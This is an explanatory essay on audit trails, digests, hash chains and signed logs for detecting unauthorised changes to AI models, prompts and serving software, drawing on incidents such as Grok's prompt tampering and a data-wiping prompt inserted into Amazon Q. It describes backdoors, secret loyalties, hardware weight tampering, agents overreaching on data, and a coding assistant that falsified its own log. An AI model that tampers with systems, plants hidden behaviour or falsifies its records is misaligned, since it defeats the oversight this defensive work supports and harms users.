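# Audit trails and the detection of unauthorised changes to AI systems

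## Unauthorised changes to AI systems and the records that reveal them

An unauthorised change to an AI system is a change to something that shapes the system's behaviour, such as the model, its written instructions or the software that carries requests to it, made without the approval that the organisation's rules require. To find such changes, security auditors and incident responders rely on an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and decisions kept so that someone else can reconstruct what changed, when and on whose authority. Where the trail has gaps, they may find an untraceable change, one that is visible in the system but that no record ties to a time, a cause or a person. An untraceable change need not be hostile, since an engineer may have fixed a fault without recording it.

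### The parts open to change

An AI system consists of a model, which is a large file of learned numbers called weights, and many other components that control what input the model gets and what happens to its output. Eight parts matter most, and different people have access to each of them.

| Part | What it does | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Staff and AI agents that can write to model storage; the supplier of a bought-in model; an intruder who reaches the storage or the server |
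| Training data | Supply the examples from which the model learns | Data engineers, labellers and data vendors; for data from the open web, anyone who publishes there |
| Training code | Sets how the examples move the weights | Engineers, coding agents, maintainers of outside software libraries |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before a user's message | Product staff, deployment accounts, anyone who can write to the file or database that holds it |
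| Settings | Fix such things as how long the model reasons | Product and operations staff; a supplier who changes a default |
| Filters | Block or rewrite certain inputs and outputs | Safety staff, filter vendors |
| Tools | Let the model look things up or act in other systems | Developers of the tools, owners of the connected systems |
| Serving software | Sends each request to a machine and runs the model there | Infrastructure engineers, cloud providers, compiler developers |

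An AI system can get worse even when its weights haven't changed. In March and April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, changed how the software kept earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Users complained that the assistant had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that it had. Anthropic's API, through which customers call the same models directly, was unaffected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that organisations keep versioned records of prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change has an author and a time.

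Attackers can also alter a model through the hardware it runs on. Eclypsium, a security firm in Portland, changed a running model's weights in a server's memory through an auxiliary chip that helps run the data centre. The attack took less than a minute, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, and in one test the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack works only from the right network and with certain protections switched off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections block it. Such tampering is a problem for auditors because it leaves the weights file on disk unchanged.

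### Who makes the changes

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four kinds of attacker who might secretly modify frontier models. They think states are the most likely, because states have money, patience and a record of sabotaging other countries' industrial systems. Terrorist groups could probably manage only crude tampering with public data. Insiders already have legitimate access, and Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

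The remaining attacker they consider is a misaligned AI agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of its successor. They judged that models at the time of writing probably could not do this but might be able to soon. Even an agent with no scheme of its own is a risk if it has write access to a prompt or a code repository, because anyone who can steer the agent can use it to make changes there.

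Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals off their list because they consider tampering less profitable than ransomware or stealing model weights. That may be true for a frontier laboratory, but it is less convincing for a system that handles insurance claims or payments, where someone could profit from a small bias in the system's outputs.

Suppliers are also a source of risk, because many organisations build on a model that someone else trained. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, warns that such a model may arrive with hidden flaws, or that somebody may alter it before the organisation trains it further. In 2023 and early 2024, people downloaded freely shared models that contained code for stealing data or opening users' machines to attackers.

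Some of the best-documented changes are mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving software in August and September of that year. A routing error sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour after engineers made a routine change to load balancing. A misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. The third fault came from a repair in which engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely word. Staff saw complaints rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular recent changes, a connection that an audit trail is meant to provide.

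### Degrading a model and planting behaviour in it

Banerjee and Aarne call deliberate tampering "sabotage" when it aims to make a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and "subversion" when it aims to plant behaviour that serves the attacker.

The mildest subversion in their account is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can detect by asking enough questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour appears only on a chosen trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only when it recognises a government project. They think the worst subversion in the long run would be a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger, though they did not believe models of the time could manage it. Most of these attacks rely on poisoned training data. But an attacker can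 also train a bad model elsewhere and replace the good one with it, or swap in a system prompt that contains a backdoor's trigger, so that a readable, harmless-looking line of text activates behaviour hidden in the weights.

In their view, sabotage is fairly easy to detect because performance monitoring and benchmarks will show the loss. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution. Its evaluations in 2025 did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. In 2026, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. These faults affected only some requests, and a saboteur could aim for the same pattern to avoid detection.

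### Why the habits of ordinary software fall short

A reviewer can read a change to source code and reason about what it will do, but cannot do the same with a change to a model's weights. Comparing two versions of the weights shows that many numbers differ, as they do after any legitimate round of training, and nobody can tell from the numbers what effect the change will have. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that even a compiled program, which is also unreadable on its face, can be reverse engineered, whereas testers can only observe a model on a small fraction of its possible inputs.

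Working practices around models are looser too. Teams clean, copy and extend datasets, often without giving the result a new version number. They train models in ad hoc steps across several systems, and no central configuration records those steps. Because training is expensive, many software libraries let engineers add new data or code to a run already under way, which creates another route for unauthorised changes that needs monitoring.

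A system prompt, by contrast, is plain text that anyone can read. The difficulty is that a new prompt can take effect at once for every user, because it needs no training and sometimes no software release. Reading a prompt is also not enough to tell what effect it will have. The line that Anthropic added on 16 April 2026 limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

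### Logs, audit trails, digests and signatures

The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. NIST's glossary defines an audit trail more strictly, as a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result.

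Ojewale and colleagues would record approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same trail as an AI system's technical records, because even a complete technical log may not show whether anybody agreed to a change. They imagine a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day, and who had approved them. In many organisations today, investigators would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads.

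An event record, meaning one entry in an audit trail, also has to identify a file more reliably than a file name can. It can do this with a digest, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file. According to NIST's glossary entry for *message digest*, changing a single bit results in "a completely different message digest". The digest of a one-line prompt is the same length as the digest of an enormous weights file, so a record can easily hold either.

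A digital signature lets people check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature does not show that the file was fit to go live. If a publisher signs a release that contains an intruder's code, the signature will still be valid.

### Four cases

With approval on one side and the record on the other, a change falls into one of four cases.

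In the ordinary case, someone with authority approves a change, the audit trail records the approval, and the running system matches what they approved. Anthropic's lower reasoning setting looks like an example. The company chose it on 4 March 2026, explained it to users inside the product, and reversed it on 7 April when they objected. Audit trails do not prevent poor decisions like this one.

A change can also be recorded but not approved. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent some hours bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised modification was made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Since xAI knew when the change was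 made, some record of it evidently existed. But someone had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

An unauthorised change is harder to spot when a change was approved but the shipped code does something different. Anthropic's caching change of 26 March 2026 was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. The shipped code kept clearing it on every later turn, so the assistant repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The fault got past several human and automated reviews and several layers of testing, and Anthropic needed more than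 a week to find the cause.

An intruder can cause the same mismatch deliberately. In July 2025, someone used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The code was a prompt for wiping data, but a syntax error kept it from running. Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) dates the insertion to 13 July, based on the public commit logs, and the release to 17 July. The insertion was therefore recorded but unapproved, and it shipped in an official release that differed from what Amazon intended. AWS later published the digest of version 1.84.0, which customers can use to identify the copy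 they should remove.

Some changes may go unrecorded. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, reported in March 2026 that its AI agent had gained write access to the database behind Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, within two hours and without a password. The database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall does not report altering any, but its *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that a single database statement could have rewritten them without a software release or a log trail. The evidence does not establish that there would have been no log trail, because a database can be configured to record every write and CodeWall does not say how McKinsey's was configured. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within hours and said it found no evidence of access to client data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*. A prompt in an ordinary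 database table still lacks the version history that code in a repository gets by default.

### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer runs a customer claims assistant whose approved system prompt is version 31. At 02:10 on 14 March, a deployment account (a login that release software uses) puts version 32 live, though nobody has approved it. The insurer discovers the change on 23 March, after a customer complains. The dwell time, the time between a change and its discovery, is nine days. At roughly 4,000 conversations a day, the assistant has held about 36,000 in that time.

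Much like Grok's, this change was recorded but not approved. The insurer knows the version number, the account and the time, but not why the change was made. It also doesn't yet know who made it, because software uses the account, and anyone able to trigger that software may be responsible. If someone had edited the text of version 31 directly in a database without changing the version number, the deployment log would have no entry for 14 March and a check of version numbers would find nothing wrong, but the digest of the prompt's text would still have changed.

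## What an audit trail has to contain

The insurer's deployment log holds a version number, an account and a time for the prompt change of 14 March. General security guidance does not require much more. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, includes a control on the content of audit records. That control, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces, covers the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. A record can include all of this without showing whether anyone agreed to the change or why anyone wanted it.

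### The fields of an event record

| Field | What it holds | What an investigator cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time, to the millisecond | Which users did the change affect? |
| Sequence number | The entry's place in the trail | Is an entry missing? Which of two close events came first? |
| Actor | The account or program that made the change | Whose access should responders suspend? |
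| On behalf of | The person or agent for whom the actor worked | Under whose authority did the actor work? |
| Event type | A fixed name from a short list | Where are the other changes of this kind? |
| Object | The component and the deployment it belongs to | Which part of which system behaved differently afterwards? |
| Digest before and after | Digests of the old and new content | Did the content change, and is this the content running now? |
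| Approval reference | The identifier of an approval entry, or "none" | Had anybody with authority agreed to this exact content? |
| Reason | A sentence or a ticket number | Was this a repair, an experiment or something nobody can explain? |
| Result | Success, failure or partial success | Did the change take effect, and everywhere? |
| Recorder | The software that wrote the entry | Could whoever made the change also have written the account of it? |

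An audit entry from an ordinary operating system can lack details that investigators need. *Machine Learning Attack Series*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, considers an attacker who replaces a model file with a backdoored one and then denies it. The blogger set Linux's audit service to watch a model file, then copied the file. The resulting entry recorded the account, the program, the time to the millisecond and that the operation succeeded. But the account was "ubuntu", a default login that several people can share, and the date was 11/10/20, which could mean 11 October or 10 November. The entry also contained no digest of the file, so a similar entry for a replaced file would not show whether the new file differed from the old one.

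The date problem is easy to fix. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which agencies from nine countries produced together, recommends using Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on every system and writing dates with the year first. xAI said Grok's prompt was changed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific, so an investigator with UTC logs would have to look for the change at about 10:15 a.m.

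The trail needs sequence numbers as well as timestamps, because timestamps cannot show that an entry is missing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost when several programs write to one log at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. Sequence numbers make such losses visible as gaps, provided a single counter issues the numbers before the programs write. If each program instead reads the last number in the file and adds one, two programs can both write entry 415, one can overwrite the other, and the numbering will look complete.

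### Who acted, and for whom

The insurer's deployment account has a valid credential and permission to deploy, so the 14 March change would pass every technical check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents and calls it the attribution gap, where an authenticated action cannot be traced to a task that a human authorised. The paper rates such an action as more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate.

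The gap widens when agents pass work to one another. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's involvement or how the add-on came to be used. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, would require every log entry to include the full chain of delegation, starting with the person who began it. Each entry would also identify the agent that chose the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority in force at the time and the outcome of each check.

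Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that investigators can't, in general, use ordinary logs to work out afterwards which task an action belonged to. In one of their examples, an agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report, all within a short time. Each step has its own trace identifier, a label that normally links the steps of one request. Grouping the events by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. All three groupings fit the log equally well. More generally, the proof shows that if nothing in the records depends on which task an action belonged to, two different assignments of actions to tasks can produce identical records.

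The software has to attach the task's identity to each action as it happens. Mishra and Sharad do this with a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway gives each task an identifier tied to an authenticated person or service and adds it to every tool call. If an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's identifier links back to the parent's. When a call arrives with no identifier, the gateway records "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field empty, so that an investigator can tell missing information from information that nobody collected.

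The "on behalf of" field identifies the user whose authority was used to make a change, but that user may know nothing about it. If an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page or a document, its actions still appear under the user who gave it the task. The field also can't account for calls that bypass the gateway, because the gateway has no record of them.

The recorder field also matters because an agent's software can omit or fabricate events in the log it keeps about itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on such a log, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. An integrity check on the log caught none of them, because a log can be intact and still lack an event that the software never wrote down. A log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The number of cases is small, but the mechanism is general enough that an investigator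 should always know which program wrote an entry.

### Why two digests

The digest recorded after a change lets investigators check whether the text running today matches the text that went live with that change, even if the version number is the same.

Recording the digest from before each change lets an investigator detect unrecorded edits without access to the old files. For any one component, the "after" digest of each entry should equal the "before" digest of the next. If the "before" digest in the insurer's entry for 14 March differs from the "after" digest in the previous entry for the prompt, somebody must have edited the prompt in between without recording it. For short settings, such as a limit on the length of a reply, the entry can hold the old and new values instead of digests.

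### Events across the life cycle

A good record format is of little use if the trail covers only deployments. The framework by Ojewale and colleagues covers stages from before training through incident response. The table uses these stages, with some regrouped.

| Stage | Events to record | Details to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Registration of a dataset, approval of its use, exceptions for particular sources | Origin, licence, version, processing steps, number of rows, digest |
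| Training | Choice of a base model, start and end of each run, each saved checkpoint | Code version, dataset version, training settings, digest of the resulting model |
| Evaluation | Each test that someone relied on for a release | Versions of the tests and scripts, scores, known limitations |
| Release | The decision to go live, the deployment, each widening of the rollout, each rollback | Model version, decision-maker, permitted users and places, conditions |
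| Serving settings | Changes to prompts, reply settings, search indexes, tools and filters | Old and new values or digests |
| Monitoring | Recurring checks, unusual filter activity, signs that behaviour is drifting | Version checked, result, current logging and retention policy |
| Incidents | Detection, assessment, decision, repair, closure | Evidence consulted, people who decided, the change that the repair reversed |

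Training produces far more detail than this, including records of individual steps, but these entries are enough to connect a live model to the run that made it.

An audit trail needs a separate entry for each changed component, even when several changes ship together. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators could not have identified those changes from a single entry reading "new version released". Ezell and colleagues recommend that every new model version have a change log covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding code.

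An agent's audit trail also has to record events that have no counterpart in older software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes the installation of skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do), access to credentials, and updates to an agent's memory. Memory updates deserve particular attention from auditors because an agent that stores notes for later sessions can change its own future behaviour without a release or prompt edit.

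Entries are more useful when they refer to one another. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence log, defines an event as a record with a type, an actor, a payload and links to the events it depends on. An auditor can follow these links from a live model back to the deployment decision, the tests behind it, the training run and the dataset. Ojewale and colleagues get a similar result by giving each model, dataset and deployment a stable identifier, which an auditor can use to filter the trail.

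The core schema proposed by Ojewale and colleagues, the set of fields that every entry shares, contains an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, the three identifiers just mentioned, a free-form "details" field, two digests and an optional signature. The digests protect the log by linking each entry to the one before it, and are not digests of the thing that changed. The schema has no dedicated fields for the person behind the actor, the approval, the reason or the result, so these would have to go into "details". Because free-form text is hard to search reliably, an organisation that adopts the schema should make these fields compulsory through a "profile", the paper's term for a set of extra required fields and rules for a particular sector.

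Their `ServingConfigChanged` event, which logs changes to serving settings, has a similar weakness for this purpose. It records the prompt template's identifier but not the prompt's digest, which the entry should also contain.

No single organisation sees all these stages. An insurer that buys its model has no access to the supplier's training records, and the supplier may not want to share them. Under the scheme of Ojewale and colleagues, the supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version and digest. An auditor can then confirm, without reading the supplier's records, that the insurer's model is the one they describe. For systems of several agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping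 the trails coherent. Someone has to be responsible because, even if every participant keeps a complete log of its own part, it may be impossible to follow a task from one log to the next.

### Approvals and waivers as entries

Most organisations record approvals somewhere, often in a ticketing system. Ojewale and colleagues record them in the audit trail itself, as three types of event. An `Approval` authorises a particular step, such as using a dataset or widening a rollout. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An `Attestation` is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that a dataset's licence covers its use. Each entry records who made the decision and why, the identifiers of whatever it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

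A common trail is useful mainly because it records the order of events in one numbered sequence. Suppose an engineer changes a prompt at night and a manager approves the ticket the next morning. If separate systems record the change and the approval, both will contain a completed record a month later. To learn that the approval came second, an investigator would have to compare the two systems' clocks and find out who can edit old tickets.

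An approval entry can also hold the digest of the text that the reviewer read, which ties the approval to that text only. Without a digest, somebody could attach a ticket that reads "update claims prompt" to either version 31 or version 32. Similarly, a waiver that expired on 1 March does not cover a change made on 14 March, even if the signature is genuine.

A shared trail also allows automatic rules. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a profile for high-risk systems that requires an approval before any completed deployment. The insurer would need to extend that rule to `ServingConfigChanged` events, since a new prompt can go live without a deployment event.

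Staff shouldn't have to enter every approval twice, because the ticketing system can write a short entry to the trail when someone approves a ticket, with a link and a digest of the ticket's contents. False approvals are a more serious worry than duplicate work. The command-line tool that Ojewale and colleagues provide for recording decisions prompts its user for the decision-maker's name. Unless the organisation controls who can run the tool and ties the name to a login, anyone with access could enter someone else's name.

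Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, to show that their audit trail design is feasible. One component attaches to a common training program and logs the start of a run, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint. Another registers datasets. A third runs in the web server and logs the digests of requests and replies. All three write to a single file, and a function checks the file and reports the first inconsistent entry. Whoever deploys the library is responsible for confidentiality.

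Ojewale and colleagues use their imagined bank and a hospital case to describe what investigators could look up in the trail. They do not measure whether it helps anyone detect an unauthorised change in live use, and they leave field experiments and studies of how auditors use such records to future work. Their library is good evidence that an organisation can collect these records with little new code, but they report no detection rate and no figure for how often staff would skip the approval step under pressure.

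### The insurer's record, written out

A complete entry for the change of 14 March would look something like this, with the digests shortened:

```
sequence:       48213
time:           2026-03-14T02:10:07.412Z
event type:     ServingConfigChanged
actor:          deploy-claims (service account)
on behalf of:   unknown (release job 7716 passed no requester)
object:         claims assistant / production / system prompt, v31 to v32
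digest before:  sha256:9c41...e07a
digest after:   sha256:52bf...19d3
approval:       none supplied
reason:         none supplied
result:         success, live on all servers
recorder:       release gateway
```

A poor record of the same event might be a single line:

```
14/03 02:10 deploy-claims: prompt updated (v32) OK
```

The short line is accurate, but an investigator who reads it on 23 March cannot tell whether the approval is missing or the log never includes approvals. In the full entry, "none supplied" means that the release gateway checked for an approval and received none. A monitoring rule could have raised an alarm on that value at 02:10, before the first of the 36,000 conversations.

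The full entry also contains a job number. This doesn't identify the person responsible, but the system that runs release jobs may have a record of who or what started job 7716. The entry would already include that identity if the insurer had set up its release software to pass it along. The digests let the investigator confirm which text was live and compare it with any saved copy. With only the short line, the investigator couldn't tell whether someone had since altered version 32 again.

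Even a complete entry can mislead. An intruder with access to the release software could type "urgent fix" as the reason and cite a genuine approval for a different change. The reason is only what somebody entered, so it is useful mostly as a claim for the investigator to check.

### Full text, digests and privacy

Nobody can recover a text from its digest. If the insurer kept only the digest of version 32 and somebody then overwrote the prompt, the insurer could prove the text had changed but could not find out what its assistant had told customers to do. System prompts are short and rarely contain personal data, so it makes sense to store every version in full. For weights, the entry can hold a digest while the file stays in model storage.

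Conversations are harder to log because they may include sensitive information, such as the medical details, bank accounts and accusations of fraud in a claims conversation. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text and suggest logging digests and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access rules. Digests protect short, predictable text less than they appear to. For example, anyone who knows the format of a policy number can compute the digest of every possible number and look for a match.

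Metadata can show that an agent went beyond its task. In another example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and then shares a detailed breakdown in a broad chat channel. An investigator can see the overreach from the kind of action, the class of resource and its sensitivity label, without reading any content.

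Metadata is not enough to show why an agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, including the model's reasoning traces, and to put only redacted versions in incident reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also calls for saving reasoning output, but acknowledges that researchers have not yet studied in depth the trade-off between forensic value, storage cost and data protection. Some customers of AI companies have agreements under which the company stores none of their conversation data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for such agreements.

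An organisation can avoid much of this tension by treating change records and conversation records separately. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, lists both kinds together, from users' prompts to who changed the model and when. But the two differ greatly in volume and sensitivity. Suppose the insurer makes 50 recorded changes a day at 2 kilobytes each. Two years of those records would take up about 73 megabytes, while two years of its 4,000 daily conversations, at 20 kilobytes each, would take up about 58 gigabytes. Even that is cheap to store, so for a firm of this size the main constraint on conversation logs is privacy, and there is little reason to limit change records. A company that serves millions of users would also have to consider storage and search times.

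### How long to keep the records

A retention period is useful only if it exceeds the dwell time. Many default periods are short. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, customers of Amazon's cloud service automatically get a history of the past 90 days of management events, such as the creation or deletion of a resource.

Suppose nobody had complained to the insurer until 12 July, 120 days after the prompt change. A 90-day log would by then reach back only to 13 April. The entry recording the change on 14 March would have expired in mid-June, and the insurer would have no records for the first 30 days of the incident, or about 120,000 conversations. The oldest surviving entries would show version 32 already in place, so an investigator could easily mistake it for the normal prompt.

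Dwell times of that length are common in some kinds of intrusion. In the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median dwell time was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired (Kutscher, 2026). A 90-day log would have lost the beginning of at least half of the espionage and IT-worker cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware. Organisations that cannot prove the extent of an intrusion may have to assume the worst and disclose it to their customers. These figures describe break-ins to computer networks, and unauthorised changes to AI systems may take more or less time to detect. But Banerjee and Aarne consider states the attackers most likely to tamper with frontier models, and intrusions by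 states tend to last longer.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that discovery can take up to 18 months. The investigation adds some months, so about two years is a reasonable minimum for keeping change records, approvals and the full text of prompts. Laws may require a different period for some systems. Older entries can move to cheaper, slower storage if investigators can still retrieve them.

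Keeping the text of every customer's conversation for two years is hard to justify. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer extends the default period when an investigation requires it, and longer storage from the outset where agents help people with financial decisions or other high-stakes tasks. An extension cannot recover text already deleted, so after a 120-day dwell time most of the affected conversations would be gone. If the insurer kept a small record of each conversation for the full two years, with the time, the claim number and the digest of the system prompt in use, it could at least identify the customers who had dealt with version 32 and reopen their claims.

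## Keeping the records from being altered

The insurer's entry for 14 March has to keep "none supplied" in its approval field for two years. During that time, anyone who can write to the log could replace those words with the number of a genuine ticket, and an investigator would then think the change to the system had been approved. Cryptography can make this kind of alteration detectable if somebody keeps a value to compare with the log in a place the person altering it can't reach, but it can't stop a person who controls a disk from altering or erasing what is on it.

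### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping. If e_i is entry number i, H is a cryptographic hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then the digest stored with the entry is

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)
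```

The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a block of zeros. Here are four entries from the insurer's log on the night of 14 March, with made-up four-character digests.

| Entry | Text | Digest in the log | Digest recomputed after an edit to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:00, filter check passed | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 01:30, search index updated, approval CH-881 | b71c | b71c |
| 3 | 02:10, prompt v31 to v32, approval none supplied | 08de | e459 |
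| 4 | 03:00, monitoring check passed | 6c90 | 1d37 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 3 to read "approval CH-902". When an auditor recomputes the digests from h_0, entries 1 and 2 match, but entry 3 gives e459 where the log has 08de. The intruder could overwrite 08de with e459, but then entry 4 wouldn't match, because its digest covers the old value. If the intruder replaces that digest too, the log ends in 1d37 instead of 6c90. So a one-line edit changes every later digest, including the last one, called the head of the chain.

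The check works only if every program turns the same entry into the same bytes. JSON, a common text format for logs, allows the same number to be written in several ways and fields to appear in any order, so an unaltered log could fail the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, avoids this by converting each entry to a standard form before hashing it. Its checking program also reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or altered content, which gives an investigator a starting point.

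### What the chain does not reveal

Someone who deletes entries 3 and 4 leaves a two-entry chain that passes every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes that keeps a hash-chained log, notes that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. An intruder who acted at 02:15 could delete the prompt change while it was still the last entry, and the 03:00 check would then link to entry 2. To notice such deletions, the auditor needs the head digest and the number of entries from another source.

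An intruder can also rebuild the whole chain, because the formula contains no secret. AuditWeave takes about 39 microseconds to record each entry in a log of 100,000, so anyone who controls the file could rewrite the whole log in about four seconds. Both AuditWeave and BioFirewall acknowledge this weakness. In BioFirewall's current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it.

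A chain also gives false entries the same protection as true ones. In the *Hearsay* experiment mentioned earlier, with 28 omissions and fabrications, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding assistant falsify its own record as it ran, so the assistant's software computed a valid chain over text that was already false.

### Signatures and changing keys

Rebuilding the chain becomes harder if each program that writes to the log signs its entries with its own secret key. An intruder who can write to the storage but has no key can't validly sign altered entries. Separate keys also show which program an entry came from. If the insurer's ticketing system and release gateway shared a key, anyone who took over the gateway could forge an approval.

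Signatures alone don't reveal that entries are missing from the end of a log, because the remaining entries are still validly signed. They also fail if an intruder takes over the machine that holds the signing key, because the intruder can then sign altered records.

Changing the key after every entry removes that power over the past. The classic design, from 1998, is by Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a secret key A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the key can produce, over the current digest of the chain. It then derives the next key from the present one:

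```
tag_j   = MAC(A_j, h_j)
A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j)
```

The machine erases A_j straight away. A hash function can't be run backwards, so a thief who steals A_{j+1} cannot work out A_j or any earlier key. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

If an intruder takes over the insurer's log server at 02:30, the key used to make the tag on the 02:10 entry is no longer on the server, so the intruder can't alter the entry without making the tag invalid. Deleting the entry would also be detectable, because the next entry's tag would have been made with the wrong key for its new position. When the server finishes a log, it writes a closing entry and then erases the last key. This exposes a log that has been cut short, because an intruder can't produce a valid closing entry at an earlier point.

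The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity. It protects only entries written before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey point out that, after that, the attacker can make the machine write anything. An attacker who breaks in after the machine writes an entry but before it replaces that entry's key can falsify that entry too.

Another weakness is that whoever holds A_0 can forge the entire log, which matters if the auditor isn't fully trusted. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) used public-key cryptography to separate the ability to write a log from the ability to verify it, so an outside auditor can check the insurer's entries without being able to forge them.

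### Copies elsewhere and write-once storage

Changing keys are mainly for machines that are often offline. Where a fast, reliable connection exists, Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written. This is easy for change records. The insurer produces only about 100 kilobytes of them a day, so it can send the complete entries and not just their digests. A copy of the head digest and the entry count would show that somebody had altered the log, but investigators would need a full copy to recover the original text.

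The copy is much less useful if the people who administer the original also administer it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for evidence about AI agents, notes that an append-only log within the operator's trust domain requires outsiders to trust the operator. A second server under the same administrator's password still protects against a failed disk or an intruder who reaches only one machine.

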